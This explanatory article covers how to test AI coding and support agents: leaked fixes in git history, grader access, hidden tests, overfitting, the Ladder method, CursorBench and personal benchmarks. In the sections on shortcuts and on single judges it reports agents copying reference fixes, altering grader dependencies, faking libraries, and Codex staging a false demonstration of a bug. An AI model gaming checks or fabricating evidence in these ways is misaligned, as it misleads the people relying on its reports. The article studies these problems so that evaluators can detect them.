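Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, addresses the problem of settings by giving each combination of agent and settings its own row, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

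### Answers left in the project's history

Git, the system that stores most projects' code, keeps every saved version. A tester who resets a task's files to their state before the fix may leave later versions, including the fix, where an agent can read them. People reported this problem in SWE-bench in 2025 and later found it in SWE-Bench Pro.

In May 2026, Datacurve, which develops the rival benchmark DeepSWE, reviewed runs on SWE-Bench Pro. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had read the fix from the stored history in more than 12% of them, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026). Most other models had not. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve labelled such runs "CHEATED".

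Artificial Analysis removed the SWE-Bench Pro tasks from its coding index in June and added DeepSWE. The company gave no reason in its version history. The timing suggests a connection with Datacurve's finding but doesn't prove one.

"Cheated" may be too strong a word for some of these runs. A programmer investigating a bug is expected to read the project's history, and a coding agent should do the same. Reading the history becomes gaming when the score is supposed to show that the agent can work out a fix by itself.

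### How much do these shortcuts raise scores?

Cursor used a model to audit 731 transcripts of Opus 4.8 at maximum effort on SWE-Bench Pro. The model was not shown which runs had passed. The audit found that the agent had copied the fix from the public web in 57% of runs and from the stored history in 9%. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix in some way.

In one task from another benchmark, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, but the bug didn't appear because the installed version of the program already included the fix. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and looked for the solution.

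Cursor then repeated the tests in a sealed harness, with the history removed and the web blocked except for downloads of software packages.

| Agent | Benchmark | Open harness | Sealed harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum effort | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Opus 4.8, maximum effort | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
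| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The scores fell by much less than one might expect from the audit. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks, but its score dropped by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without the shortcut. Dan and colleagues saw a similar pattern with an unnamed model. It had passed 351 tasks after copying the reference solution from GitHub, and it still passed 237 of them when they blocked GitHub.

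The drop was still large enough to change rankings. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth to last among 18 combinations of model and effort. Composer is Cursor's own model, which makes this result more credible. But Cursor also has its own benchmark built from non-public code, so it has something to gain if readers distrust public benchmarks.

Some of the drop may not be due to gaming, because a sealed harness also blocks useful documentation and some results change by chance. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of SWE-Bench Pro in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Chance alone would have produced similar numbers of changes in each direction, so it can't explain most of that loss.

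A model doesn't take shortcuts at a fixed rate. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 5% of runs, far less often than Opus 4.8 looked up fixes in Cursor's test. The newer model may behave better, but the two tests also used different setups. Jain notes that attempts at shortcuts became more common when Cursor instructed a model to keep working without stopping.

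### When the agent can reach the grader

An agent can also affect the grader. The original SWE-Bench Pro ran its hidden tests in the same environment the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a simple script could get full marks by altering a program the grader relied on, without changing any of the project's code.

Less blatantly, some real agents made a fake copy of a software library they needed when they couldn't download it. Their code then passed the tests in the agent's environment but failed in a clean one, where the fake didn't exist. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in three tasks, and Opus 5 and Inkling did it too. These agents may only have been trying to get the code to run, but without a second check they would all have received credit for code that didn't work elsewhere.

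The repairs follow from these cases:

- The evaluation harness copies the agent's changes into a fresh environment and runs the tests there.
- During the trial, the agent can contact only the server that runs its model.
- Someone checks the submitted changes for imitation libraries, which a fresh environment would carry over with everything else.

Terminal-Bench 4.1 also prevents the agent's code from interfering with the grader. If a test has to run that code, it does so in a separate process with limited permissions.

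Artificial Analysis has checked for gaming since August 2026. On Terminal-Bench, a model reviews the transcript of every attempt that passed the tests, and the attempt scores zero if the agent tampered with the grader or obtained the answer from elsewhere. Agents are allowed to read documentation, and an attempt still counts if the agent searched for the answer, didn't find it and then solved the task. The company also calculates how many attempts lost a pass this way, since the corrected score doesn't show that.

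A near-perfect score isn't by itself evidence of gaming. After Dan and colleagues sealed the environment and repaired or removed 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks, Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the tasks they kept. The earlier version had been rejecting correct work and accepting copied work. Opus 5 may also have remembered some of the fixes, since all of them were public before its release.

### Visible and hidden tests

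Programmers often let a coding agent run some tests while it works. This helps the agent find its mistakes, but the agent can also write code aimed at passing those particular tests. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has 119 tasks in scientific software, each with public tests that the agent can see and private tests that run only after it submits its work. Xu, Lu and colleagues tested eight agents, including these four.

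| Model | Average public score | Average private score | Tasks with every private test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 75.6% | 40.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.6% | 75.1% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0% | 73.2% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.6% | 51.8% | 14.3% |

Opus 5 and Qwen had the same score on the public tests, but Opus 5 passed every private test on more than three times as many tasks as Qwen did. A team that looked only at the public tests would have thought the two were equally good.

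Xu and colleagues compare Opus 5's public score of 96.6% with its private score of 47.9%, which makes the gap look larger than it is. The public score is an average that gives partial credit, while the private score gives credit only when every private test passes. The fair comparison is between the public average of 96.6% and the private average of 75.1%.

Even that 21-point gap doesn't measure gaming, because the private tests deliberately cover conditions that the public ones don't, and an agent can pass the public tests with honest but incomplete work. The researchers sorted 639 failures from the eight agents by cause and put 98 (15%) in a group that combines misguided investigation with repairs that treat only the visible symptom. In most of the others, the agent misunderstood the science, repaired only part of the software or wrote a fix that didn't work for new cases.

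The kettle shop could likewise show the agent the $25 test from its double-refund task and keep the test with two earlier refunds hidden.

### How a team overfits to its own tests

Overfitting happens when a team improves its agent's score on particular tasks more than the agent's performance on the real work. It can happen even if everyone is honest and the agent takes no shortcuts.

Suppose the kettle shop writes 20 versions of its support agent's instructions and runs each one once on the same 50 tasks. All 20 are equally good, with a true pass rate of 60%. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 6.9 points, so some versions will score well above 60% by luck. The best of 20 independent results is, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

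$$60\% + 1.87 \times 6.9\% \approx 73\%.$$

The shop would adopt the winning version and believe it had gained 13 points, while its customers would notice no difference. This false gain grows with the number of versions compared and shrinks with the number of tasks in the test.

| Versions tried | Average best score, 50 tasks | Average best score, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 64% |
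| 20 | 73% | 66% |
| 100 | 77% | 69% |

These figures assume that each version's luck is independent. But every version is tested on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise all their scores. If half the variance is shared in this way, the best of 20 versions would average about 69% on 50 tasks, which is still nine points too high. A coding agent could write and test a hundred versions overnight.

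Besides luck, another cause is that developers may respond to a failed trial with too narrow a fix. The shop might add the instruction "If a delivery was late, check for an earlier refund". This fixes the test case but not the case of a customer who was already refunded for a missing lid. "Check for earlier refunds on every order" would help with both.

Tuning to a faulty test can make an agent worse. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which agents were told to reach a stated score but passed only if they exceeded it. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. A team that tuned its agent to pass such tasks would teach it to disregard users' instructions.

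### The held-out part and the Ladder method

Held-out tasks reveal overfitting because they had no role in choosing the winner. If the shop picks the best of its 20 versions on the first 50 tasks and then runs that version once on new ones, the expected score is 60% again. With ten held-out tasks, the standard error is about 15 points, so a drop from 73% to 60% could easily go unnoticed. With 50, it is about 7 points, so the same drop is easier to see but could still be missed.

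If the shop instead runs all 20 versions on the held-out tasks and keeps the one with the highest score, that score again averages 73%. Reading the held-out transcripts to improve the instructions causes the same problem more quickly.

In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a way to limit the damage from repeated looks, called the Ladder. They designed it for machine-learning competitions, in which entrants submit many attempts and see a score on hidden data after each one. The Ladder displays a new score only if it beats the best one so far by more than a chosen step. If s is the new score, R the best score displayed so far and η the step, the next displayed score is

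$$R_{\text{new}}=\begin{cases}s\text{, rounded to the nearest multiple of }\eta & \text{if } s>R+\eta\\ R & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

(Blum and Hardt used error rates, where lower is better. This version is reversed to suit pass rates.)

Suppose the shop's best displayed score is 60% and the step is 10 points. Versions that score 54% and 66% on the held-out part both get the reply "60%", while a version that scores 74% gets "70%". The developers can't tell the first two apart, so they can't use small, lucky differences to guide their next change.

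Blum and Hardt proved that the displayed best score stays close to the true one even if entrants base each attempt on all the earlier replies. For k attempts on n tasks, the error is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Extra attempts raise the bound only slightly because k appears only inside the logarithm. But the bound is useful only for large test sets. With 20 attempts on 50 tasks, it is about 0.5, or 50 percentage points, even before any constant factor.

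A small team can instead calculate the risk directly. Suppose the display shows the correct score, 60%, and the team tries 19 more versions that are no better. With 50 tasks and a 10-point step, the chance that at least one of them gets a new, higher score displayed is about 65%. A 20-point step reduces this to about 1% but hides any real improvement smaller than 20 points. With 200 tasks, a 10-point step reduces the chance to about 3%. The Ladder prevents the team from acting on differences that the test set is too small to measure, but it doesn't make the set more precise.

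### Who has a reason to game a private test?

Developers have good reasons to care about public scores. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that AI companies use them to promote new models and customers use them to decide what to buy. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail containing audit results, the requirements its hidden tests assume, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

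Outside developers have little ability or reason to tune their agents to a private test set. If a kettle shop tests agents on its own tasks, for example, developers don't know what the tasks are and get no publicity for doing well on them. The main exception is a supplier who wants the shop's business. If the shop hands over its tasks for a demonstration, the supplier can tune its agent to them first. The shop should run the trial itself, on tasks the supplier hasn't seen.

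People inside the shop may have stronger motives, since a developer wants the new instructions to work and a manager may have promised to launch the agent by Christmas. Even honest people may try another version after a disappointing score. It helps if the shop decides in advance how many times to run the held-out part, and has someone who isn't tuning the agent run it. The shop should also record how many versions it tried, because a score of 73% after trying one version is much better evidence than the same score after trying 20.

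Keeping a test private doesn't stop an agent from taking shortcuts, because the agent can find a weakness during the trial. The tasks in FrontierCode 2.0 are unpublished, but they involve changes to open-source projects, so Artificial Analysis still has to check whether agents looked up the original solution. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude read the history left by earlier trials.

The kettle shop's refund test could have a similar weakness. Suppose the grader looks for a $40 refund in the database, and the agent can edit the database directly. If the refund tool times out, the agent might add the missing row and pass the test, even though the customer has received nothing. To prevent this, the shop can give the agent only the permissions it would have in real use and have the grader check the stand-in payment service's records, which the agent can't edit.

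## Do private tests and public leaderboards agree?

Private tests and public leaderboards mostly agree about which agents are much better than others, but often disagree about how the top agents rank. The evidence is limited because few companies publish their private test results. The best-documented case is CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' work and uses to score its own models and its rivals'. Cursor keeps the tasks secret but publishes the scores, so outsiders can compare its rankings with public ones.

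### How Cursor turns finished work into tasks

Cursor's tool Cursor Blame traces code that an engineer has committed back to the agent request that produced it. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that this supplies both parts of a task, the engineer's request and a solution the engineer accepted. If the kettle shop had such a tool, it might trace the September fix back to a developer's request, "full refund pays too much, fix".

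The method starts from committed code, so it misses requests that the engineer gave up on because an agent handled them so badly. An agent also helped write each accepted solution, which could favour agents that write similar code.

Cursor keeps the requests in CursorBench short because developers write short requests. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median CursorBench request had 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. But the median solution changed 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an article about Cursor's testing, describes a task consisting of an error trace and the word "fix". In another task, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the agent has to notice the mistake.

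In one published example, an engineer complains that a job ended with the message "failed after 3 attempts", although the second and third attempts had succeeded. The agent gets a link to the code and access to the server logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in the tool that translates the code into an older form of the language. The translated program keeps the error from the first attempt and raises it again at the end.

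Vague requests can still meet Anthropic's advice that two experts should reach the same verdict on any attempt, as long as the grader accepts every reasonable solution. Cursor uses model graders that work in steps, which Jain calls "agentic graders". Jain describes them as reliable but doesn't report how often they agree with people.

### The current results

Cursor replaces or extends the tasks every few months. Version 3.0 covered editing, restructuring and repairing code. Later versions added planning, code review and following instructions, and version 4.0 added long jobs. The table shows Cursor's reported scores on version 4.1 for selected models, each at its highest-scoring setting, as of 1 December 2026.

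| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 65.4% | $10.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 61.3% | $48.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58.1% | $11.88 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI, with Cursor | 48.6% | $10.19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 48.4% | $1.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 40.9% | $7.60 |

Haiku 5.5 matched Grok 4.7 at about a ninth of the cost. Cursor warns that small differences may not be meaningful, but the leaderboard doesn't give a margin of error or the number of tasks, so readers can't work out which differences are meaningful.

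Scores from different versions aren't comparable. Version 4.1 only changed the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time, yet Gemini 4 Argon scored 3.6 points higher at high effort than in Cursor's version 4.0 table, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 4.9 points lower at medium effort.

### Does CursorBench match developers' experience?

Jain reports that CursorBench rankings match developers' experience in Cursor more closely than public benchmarks do. Cursor measures that experience by combining several signals from live use, about both the interaction and the quality of the output. It looks for agreement among these signals because any single one could be misleading.

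The evidence is a chart that plots benchmark results against these live measures. Jain doesn't define the measures or give a correlation. The chart covers models available in March 2026, so it can't show whether version 4.1, which has many different tasks, still matches live use.

Jain also doesn't say whether Cursor assigned models to developers at random for this comparison. If developers chose their own, the live measures could be unfair to some models. For example, developers might save the hardest problems for the most expensive model, which could then fail more often than the others even if it were the best at every kind of problem.

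CursorBench runs models in Cursor's own agent harness on requests from Cursor users, so it plausibly predicts experience in Cursor better than a set of old GitHub issues does. For the same reason, its scores apply less well outside Cursor. According to LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), Cursor attributed part of Fable 5.2's score to improvements in Cursor's prompts and harness, which someone running the model in another harness won't get.

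### Can a company fairly test the models it sells?

Cursor has an interest in the results because it develops models that appear on its own leaderboard, and outsiders can't examine the tasks or repeat the test. SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor also put it in the same corporate group as Grok, as the market research firm IDC (2026) points out, and Cursor trained Grok 4.7 jointly with SpaceXAI. Anthropic's article calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it sells access to models from many companies, but its ties to Grok have made that description harder to defend.

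Other sites repeat the scores without running the tests themselves. Epoch AI, for example, includes CursorBench among its benchmarks but takes the results from Cursor's leaderboard, so matching scores on the two sites are not independent confirmation.

Cursor does not seem to have rigged its leaderboard in its own favour. Rivals' models have usually led it, including Fable 5 in July, Opus 5.5 in October and Gemini 4 Neon in December. Grok 4.7's best result was 22nd of the 53 combinations of model and setting in version 4.1, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 was 69th of 77 in version 4.0.

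A test can favour a model without ranking it first. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses in a footnote that the model's training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code, which gave it an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor couldn't determine how large the advantage was. It left the score out of the launch and marked Grok 4.5 with an asterisk on the version 3.2 leaderboard. A few months earlier, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* had said that using internal tasks completely avoided this kind of contamination. Private tasks are kept out of other companies' training data, but a company that trains models on its own code can accidentally include them in its own.

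A comparison with another benchmark suggests the advantage may have been large. Grok 4.5 trailed Fable 5 by about 4 points on CursorBench 3.2. On DeepSWE, which runs every model in a neutral harness, it trailed by 17 points (53% to 70%), according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. The leak may explain much of that difference, but so may the trillions of tokens of Cursor data deliberately included in Grok 4.5's training, which would have made the model familiar with Cursor's harness and users. That familiarity could also help people who use Grok in Cursor.

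Grok 4.6 then took first place on CursorBench 3.2 in August, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) reported. It lost the lead when Cursor introduced new tasks.

| Model, at its best setting | CursorBench 3.2 | CursorBench 4.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 70.8% | 41.4% | −29.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.0% | 46.6% | −23.4 points |
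| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.2% | 41.7% | −25.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64.9% | 41.3% | −23.6 points |

All four models scored lower on the new tasks, but Grok 4.6's score fell the most. The model may have had an advantage on the old tasks, although Cursor had said it would remove the leaked code from the training data of later models. Or it may be worse at long tasks, which version 4.0 emphasises. Either way, replacing the tasks hurt a model from Cursor's own corporate group, which is better evidence of good faith than a rival's model ranking first.

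Cursor's staff also investigate surprising results. When Fable 5 set a record of 72.9% on version 3.1, they suspected cheating, read its transcripts on the hardest tasks, and concluded that it had solved them properly. This account comes from Anthropic, which develops Fable, and outsiders can't read the transcripts.

### Another company's private test

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, also keeps the tasks in its FrontierCode benchmark unpublished. The grading criteria cover whether the code works and whether a project's maintainers would accept it. Four models appear in both *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) and CursorBench 4.0, so their rankings can be compared.

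| Model | CursorBench 4.0 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.9% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder | 50.4% | 24.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 46.3% | 28.6% |

Opus 5.5 came first on both tests, and Argon ranked above Muse Wonder on both. Grok 4.7 came last on CursorBench but second on FrontierCode. If Cursor's current tasks favoured Grok, one would expect it to rank higher on CursorBench instead. The three lower models were only 4.3 points apart on FrontierCode, so their order there could be partly luck.

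Harder tasks can also change a ranking within one company's benchmark. Between FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0, Cognition added larger tasks, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. The gap between the best and worst of six models grew from 7.6 to 21.6 points. Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from third to last, while the other five models stayed in the same order.

### When a disagreement is really a tie

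Some apparent disagreements arise because a public benchmark no longer separates the best models. BestHub's *Cursor's Own Large‑Model Benchmark Shakes Up SWE‑bench Rankings* compares scores on SWE-bench and CursorBench 3. The CursorBench figures seem to come from Cursor's charts, so they are approximate.

| Model | SWE-bench | CursorBench 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 58.2% |
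| Gemini 3.1 | 80.6% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 56.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 37.9% |
| Composer 1.5 | 74.8% | 44.2% |

The two tests agree more than BestHub's description of a reshuffled ranking suggests. Both put the same four models above Sonnet 4.5 and Composer 1.5. Those four are within 0.9 points of one another on SWE-bench. If these are scores on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, as they appear to be, each has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so SWE-bench barely ranks the four models, and a different order on CursorBench doesn't contradict it. The tests also differ on the order of the other two models, and CursorBench ranks Composer 1.5, which is Cursor's own model, higher than SWE-bench does.

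Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by about 10 points on CursorBench 3, a private benchmark. It also won by 5.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder public benchmark than SWE-bench, when the Center for AI Safety ran both models in the same harness. On the older SWE-bench, their scores were almost identical because they were too close to the benchmark's limit to show the improvement. A buyer who looked only at SWE-bench could have missed it.

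Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro includes both public tasks and commercial tasks, which use code from startups that isn't on the web. When Deng and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2025, the best models resolved about 23% of the public tasks but fewer than 20% of the commercial ones. The drop is consistent with models benefiting from having seen public code in training. But the commercial projects may also have been harder, and comparing different tasks can't separate the two explanations. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since leading models have passed 80% on the public tasks. OpenAI later found many of those public tasks to be broken.

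The comparisons support using a public leaderboard to rule out weak agents, but they give little support for using one to choose between agents a few points apart. They cover only a handful of models and only coding tasks. Agreement between two coding tests is weak evidence about how well either would predict an agent's performance at handling refunds for a shop.

### Secret questions with a published method

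Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that every benchmark should keep its content private, to prevent contamination and gaming, and make its design public, so that people can judge whether to trust the results. The content includes the questions, the answers and the scoring rules. The design is a statement of what ability the benchmark is meant to measure, with evidence that its scores do measure it.

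They take the SAT, the American university admissions test, as their example. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. AI tests need more protection than the SAT because an AI company that receives the questions through its API could store them all, whereas a student forgets most of them.

Truong and colleagues also draw on economic models of incentives. In one, a manager rewards workers on several measures but doesn't reveal how much each will count. This can lead workers to spread their effort more evenly instead of concentrating on the measure that is easiest to raise. The result holds only under certain conditions, such as when workers dislike risk. A model developer that doesn't know what a test contains might likewise work on general ability. However, openness about the test can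 work better if developers would use the information to make real improvements.

Some critics of partly hidden benchmarks want everything published, because hidden parts can conceal bias and favour companies with inside access. They would deal with contamination by continually adding tasks. Others would hide everything, because they consider preventing memorisation more important than letting outsiders repeat a test. Truong and colleagues support partly hidden benchmarks mainly with case studies, and don't test whether they predict real performance better.

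Their division is also unclear about grading, because they count scoring rules as private content in one place but include scoring criteria in the public design in another. This matters for CursorBench because a reader might accept secret tasks but still want to know what its graders reward. Cursor has published the sources and types of its tasks, along with an example. It lacks an equivalent of the College Board's studies, with defined live measures and a figure for how well each version's scores predict them.

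Ganhotra would require an audit trail for internal benchmarks as well as public ones. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 shows why. The company reported 73.1% on an internal coding test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no scores for other companies' models and didn't describe how it had built or checked the test. On an internal coding evaluation, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model. A customer can't tell from either comparison whether the new model is better than a competitor's.

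Cursor could publish an audit trail without revealing its tasks. It could report how many tasks it has, how many it removed after review, how often its graders agree with engineers, and a second set of scores that leaves out tasks from code its own models may have seen. Its footnote about Grok 4.5 already provides a small part of this. Readers would still have to trust Cursor's figures unless it let an outside auditor see the tasks.

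### What public benchmarks do better

A public benchmark can cover more agents because anyone can run it without the owner's cooperation. CursorBench 4.1, by contrast, covers 12 models but none from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, so it can't be used to compare GPT-6 Astra with Gemini 4 Neon. IDC reports that OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor has reduced Cursor's direct access to OpenAI's models, which may explain why they are missing.

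Outsiders can also check results on public benchmarks, which they couldn't do if each company used its own private test. The Center for AI Safety ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro in the same simple harness, and Opus 4.6 scored higher, 56.7% to 50.5%. The companies' own figures had put GPT-5.4 ahead, with OpenAI reporting 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and Anthropic reporting 53.4% for Opus 4.6. When the Center ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness, it scored 54.7%, so the harness explains part of OpenAI's higher figure.

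Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a new run of the official SWE-bench leaderboard because its scores didn't come from the companies that develop the models.

Public use improves the tasks as well. Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks for version 4.0 after users reported faults or leaderboard runs revealed them. It also removed tasks that all the latest models solved in five out of five attempts. Its version numbers show whether a change is large enough to require retesting agents.

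Finally, reading a leaderboard costs almost nothing. Suppose the kettle shop's developers had 40 coding tasks as demanding as CursorBench's and wanted four trials of each. At Cursor's average costs, those 160 trials would come to about $1,900 for Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting (160 × $11.88) and about $7,700 for Fable 5.2 at its maximum. The developers can't afford to test every model this way, but they could test two or three that have done well on public leaderboards.

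Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) recommends using benchmarks to rule out incapable models and a team's own tests to make the final choice. The article overstates its case when it says that a score carries no information about work the benchmark didn't test, because then scores couldn't rule out any models for that work. Microsoft also suggests starting with five to ten scenarios, which is enough to find obvious problems but too few to choose between two good models. Even if one model won five of ten tasks and tied the other five, the difference wouldn't be statistically significant.

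### Checking tests against live use

A private test set can misrepresent the work it was built to cover if its tasks are out of date or its grader rewards something users don't care about. Jain says Cursor's live measures catch cases where an agent's output looks correct to a grader but works worse for developers. A team can look for such cases with a live experiment, which compares two versions of an agent with real users.

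In a live experiment, the team randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results. Random assignment makes the two groups similar in every other way, including how difficult their requests are. Cursor used this method to measure how much its agent benefited from semantic search, a tool that finds code by meaning instead of exact words. It removed the tool and found that it mattered most for questions about large codebases, which a single overall score might have hidden.

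For the kettle shop, an experiment might work like this:

1. Run both versions of the support agent on the private test set, and stop if the new one breaks an important rule, such as the identity check.
2. Assign each customer to one version at random, and keep that customer on the same version if they write again.
3. Start with a small share of customers, in case the new version makes expensive mistakes.
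4. Compare how many customers have to write again within a week, how many refunds a colleague has to correct and how much each version costs.

The shop should choose these measures and the length of the experiment before it starts. Otherwise, someone could end the experiment when the results look good or pick whichever measure improved.

The main difficulty is that a small shop has too few customers to measure small improvements with live experiments, although it can catch serious failures. Suppose 10% of customers currently have to write again, and the shop hopes the new version will reduce this to 8%. By the formula for comparing two pass rates, it would need about 3,200 requests for each version. With 500 refund requests a month, that would take almost 13 months, and both versions would be out of date by then. If the new version instead doubled the rate to 20%, the shop could detect this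 with about 200 requests for each version, which would take less than a month. Cursor has far more traffic and can detect much smaller differences.

Monitoring is cheaper. The shop gives everyone the new version, tracks the same measures over time and has a person read a random sample of transcripts each week. The transcripts can reveal requests that nobody thought to put in the test set, such as a refund on a gift someone else bought. But without a comparison group, the shop can't be sure what caused a change. If more customers write twice in January, the new agent may be worse, or people may be returning Christmas presents.

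Live measures can also be wrong in ways that a test set can correct. An agent that refunds too much might look excellent when judged by how few customers write again, because overpaid customers may not complain. The agent would fail the private test, where the grader checks the refund amount. Similarly, developers may accept code that looks good but breaks a month later.

When the test set and live use disagree, the transcripts usually show which is right. If the new version passes more tasks but more customers write in again, the shop can read those customers' conversations. It might find that the agent issues the right refund but never says when the money will arrive. The shop can then add a task to the test set that checks whether the agent gives the date.

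## What can one user not learn by testing alone?

At the kettle shop, colleagues can check one another's grading, and customers write in when something goes wrong. A programmer choosing a coding agent for their own work often has neither kind of help. Most such programmers test informally, by giving a new model a few jobs from their week and comparing its work with their usual model's.

For *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues surveyed 51 people about this habit, which users call "vibe-testing". Of these, 82% had done it, most often with tasks from their own work or by comparing two models side by side. When judging answers, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well the answer fitted their way of working. Most (86%) had found that a model felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested, but the survey can't show whether the benchmark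 or the user was wrong in those cases. The respondents also aren't typical users, because they volunteered through social media and nearly all were technical people who used AI daily.

### Personal benchmarks

Some people give every new model the same favourite prompts, which makes their impressions easier to compare. A scripted personal benchmark also runs the prompts and checks the answers automatically.

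*My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024) describes an early example, a set of nearly 100 tests taken from Carlini's own chats. One test asks for a C program that draws an American flag. The software runs the program and has another model identify the flag in the picture. Carlini types each question plainly, without tricks to raise scores, and doesn't mind if a model has memorised the answer, because a memorised answer is just as useful. Carlini doesn't claim that the benchmark measures general ability.

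ezyang (2025), in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, built on Carlini's software but added a task only when a leading model had failed it. In one task, a model had to adapt a program that turns recordings of a command line into animated images, so that it produced plain text instead. The model grouped the frames differently from the original until ezyang explained the grouping in the prompt. ezyang started the benchmark to find out whether changes to standing instructions had any effect.

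The programming blog AkitaOnRails shows how much work such a benchmark can take. Its author had each model build a chat application from the same prompt, then graded the code by hand. According to AkitaOnRails' *LLM Coding Benchmark (May 2026)* (2026), the author had said that several models made up functions in a software library, but then checked the library's source code instead of relying on memory and found that some of them had written correct code.

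By July, 15 of the 40 results were in the top tier, so the author wrote a harder test. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 58 on the old test and 95 on the new one, but the harness, requirements and grading had also changed, so AkitaOnRails (2026) doesn't treat the 37 points as an improvement in the model. By autumn the benchmark was in its fourth version, which AkitaOnRails describes as an application with real security flaws planted in it. Retesting the models took nine days and cost more than $4,000.

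### The case for a single judge

One person can still be the best judge of an agent's work. In hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide based on questions from more than 5,000 students, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar advise most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one expert as a "benevolent dictator". The expert listens to colleagues but has the final say on what counts as good. For customer support, hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) suggests giving this role to the customer service director.

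A single judge avoids long arguments over labels and applies knowledge that is hard to put into a rubric. For example, the kettle shop's support manager knows that customers who receive a refund without an apology often write back to complain. Husain and Shankar recommend that the expert read at least 30 transcripts before an AI tool suggests any problems, because early suggestions can bias the expert's judgment. They advise continuing to about 100, or until new transcripts show no new kinds of failure.

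An expert may also notice when an agent's evidence is false. The essay *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes how a programmer asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named one and produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. The programmer was suspicious, tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had staged the failure in an artificial browser environment. Someone who didn't know the software might have accepted the video.

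Husain and Shankar make an exception for large organisations and those that work across several fields or cultures, which may need more than one judge. Those judges should label the same examples separately before discussing them.

### How one person's judgement can mislead

One person's test tasks reflect that person's habits, so the model that does best on them could be the wrong choice for a colleague who writes requests differently. Itzhak and colleagues tested how much this matters by rewriting short programming problems to suit imagined users, then having models judge the answers from each user's point of view. When they compared GPT-5.1 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B for an imagined beginner, one model's win rate was 3% on the original problems, 6% on rewrites that weren't aimed at the user, and 77% on the personalised ones. The size of the effect may be different for real people using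 agents, because the users were imaginary and the problems needed only one reply.

Collecting only failures adds another bias. Suppose two agents each solve 80% of a programmer's requests, but their failures are unrelated. The programmer uses Agent A every day and saves 20 requests that it always fails. Agent A scores zero on this set, while Agent B solves about 16 of the 20. The programmer would conclude that B is far better, although the two are equally good. ezyang's rule is useful for checking whether a new model fixes old problems, but not for fairly comparing that model with the one whose failures were collected.

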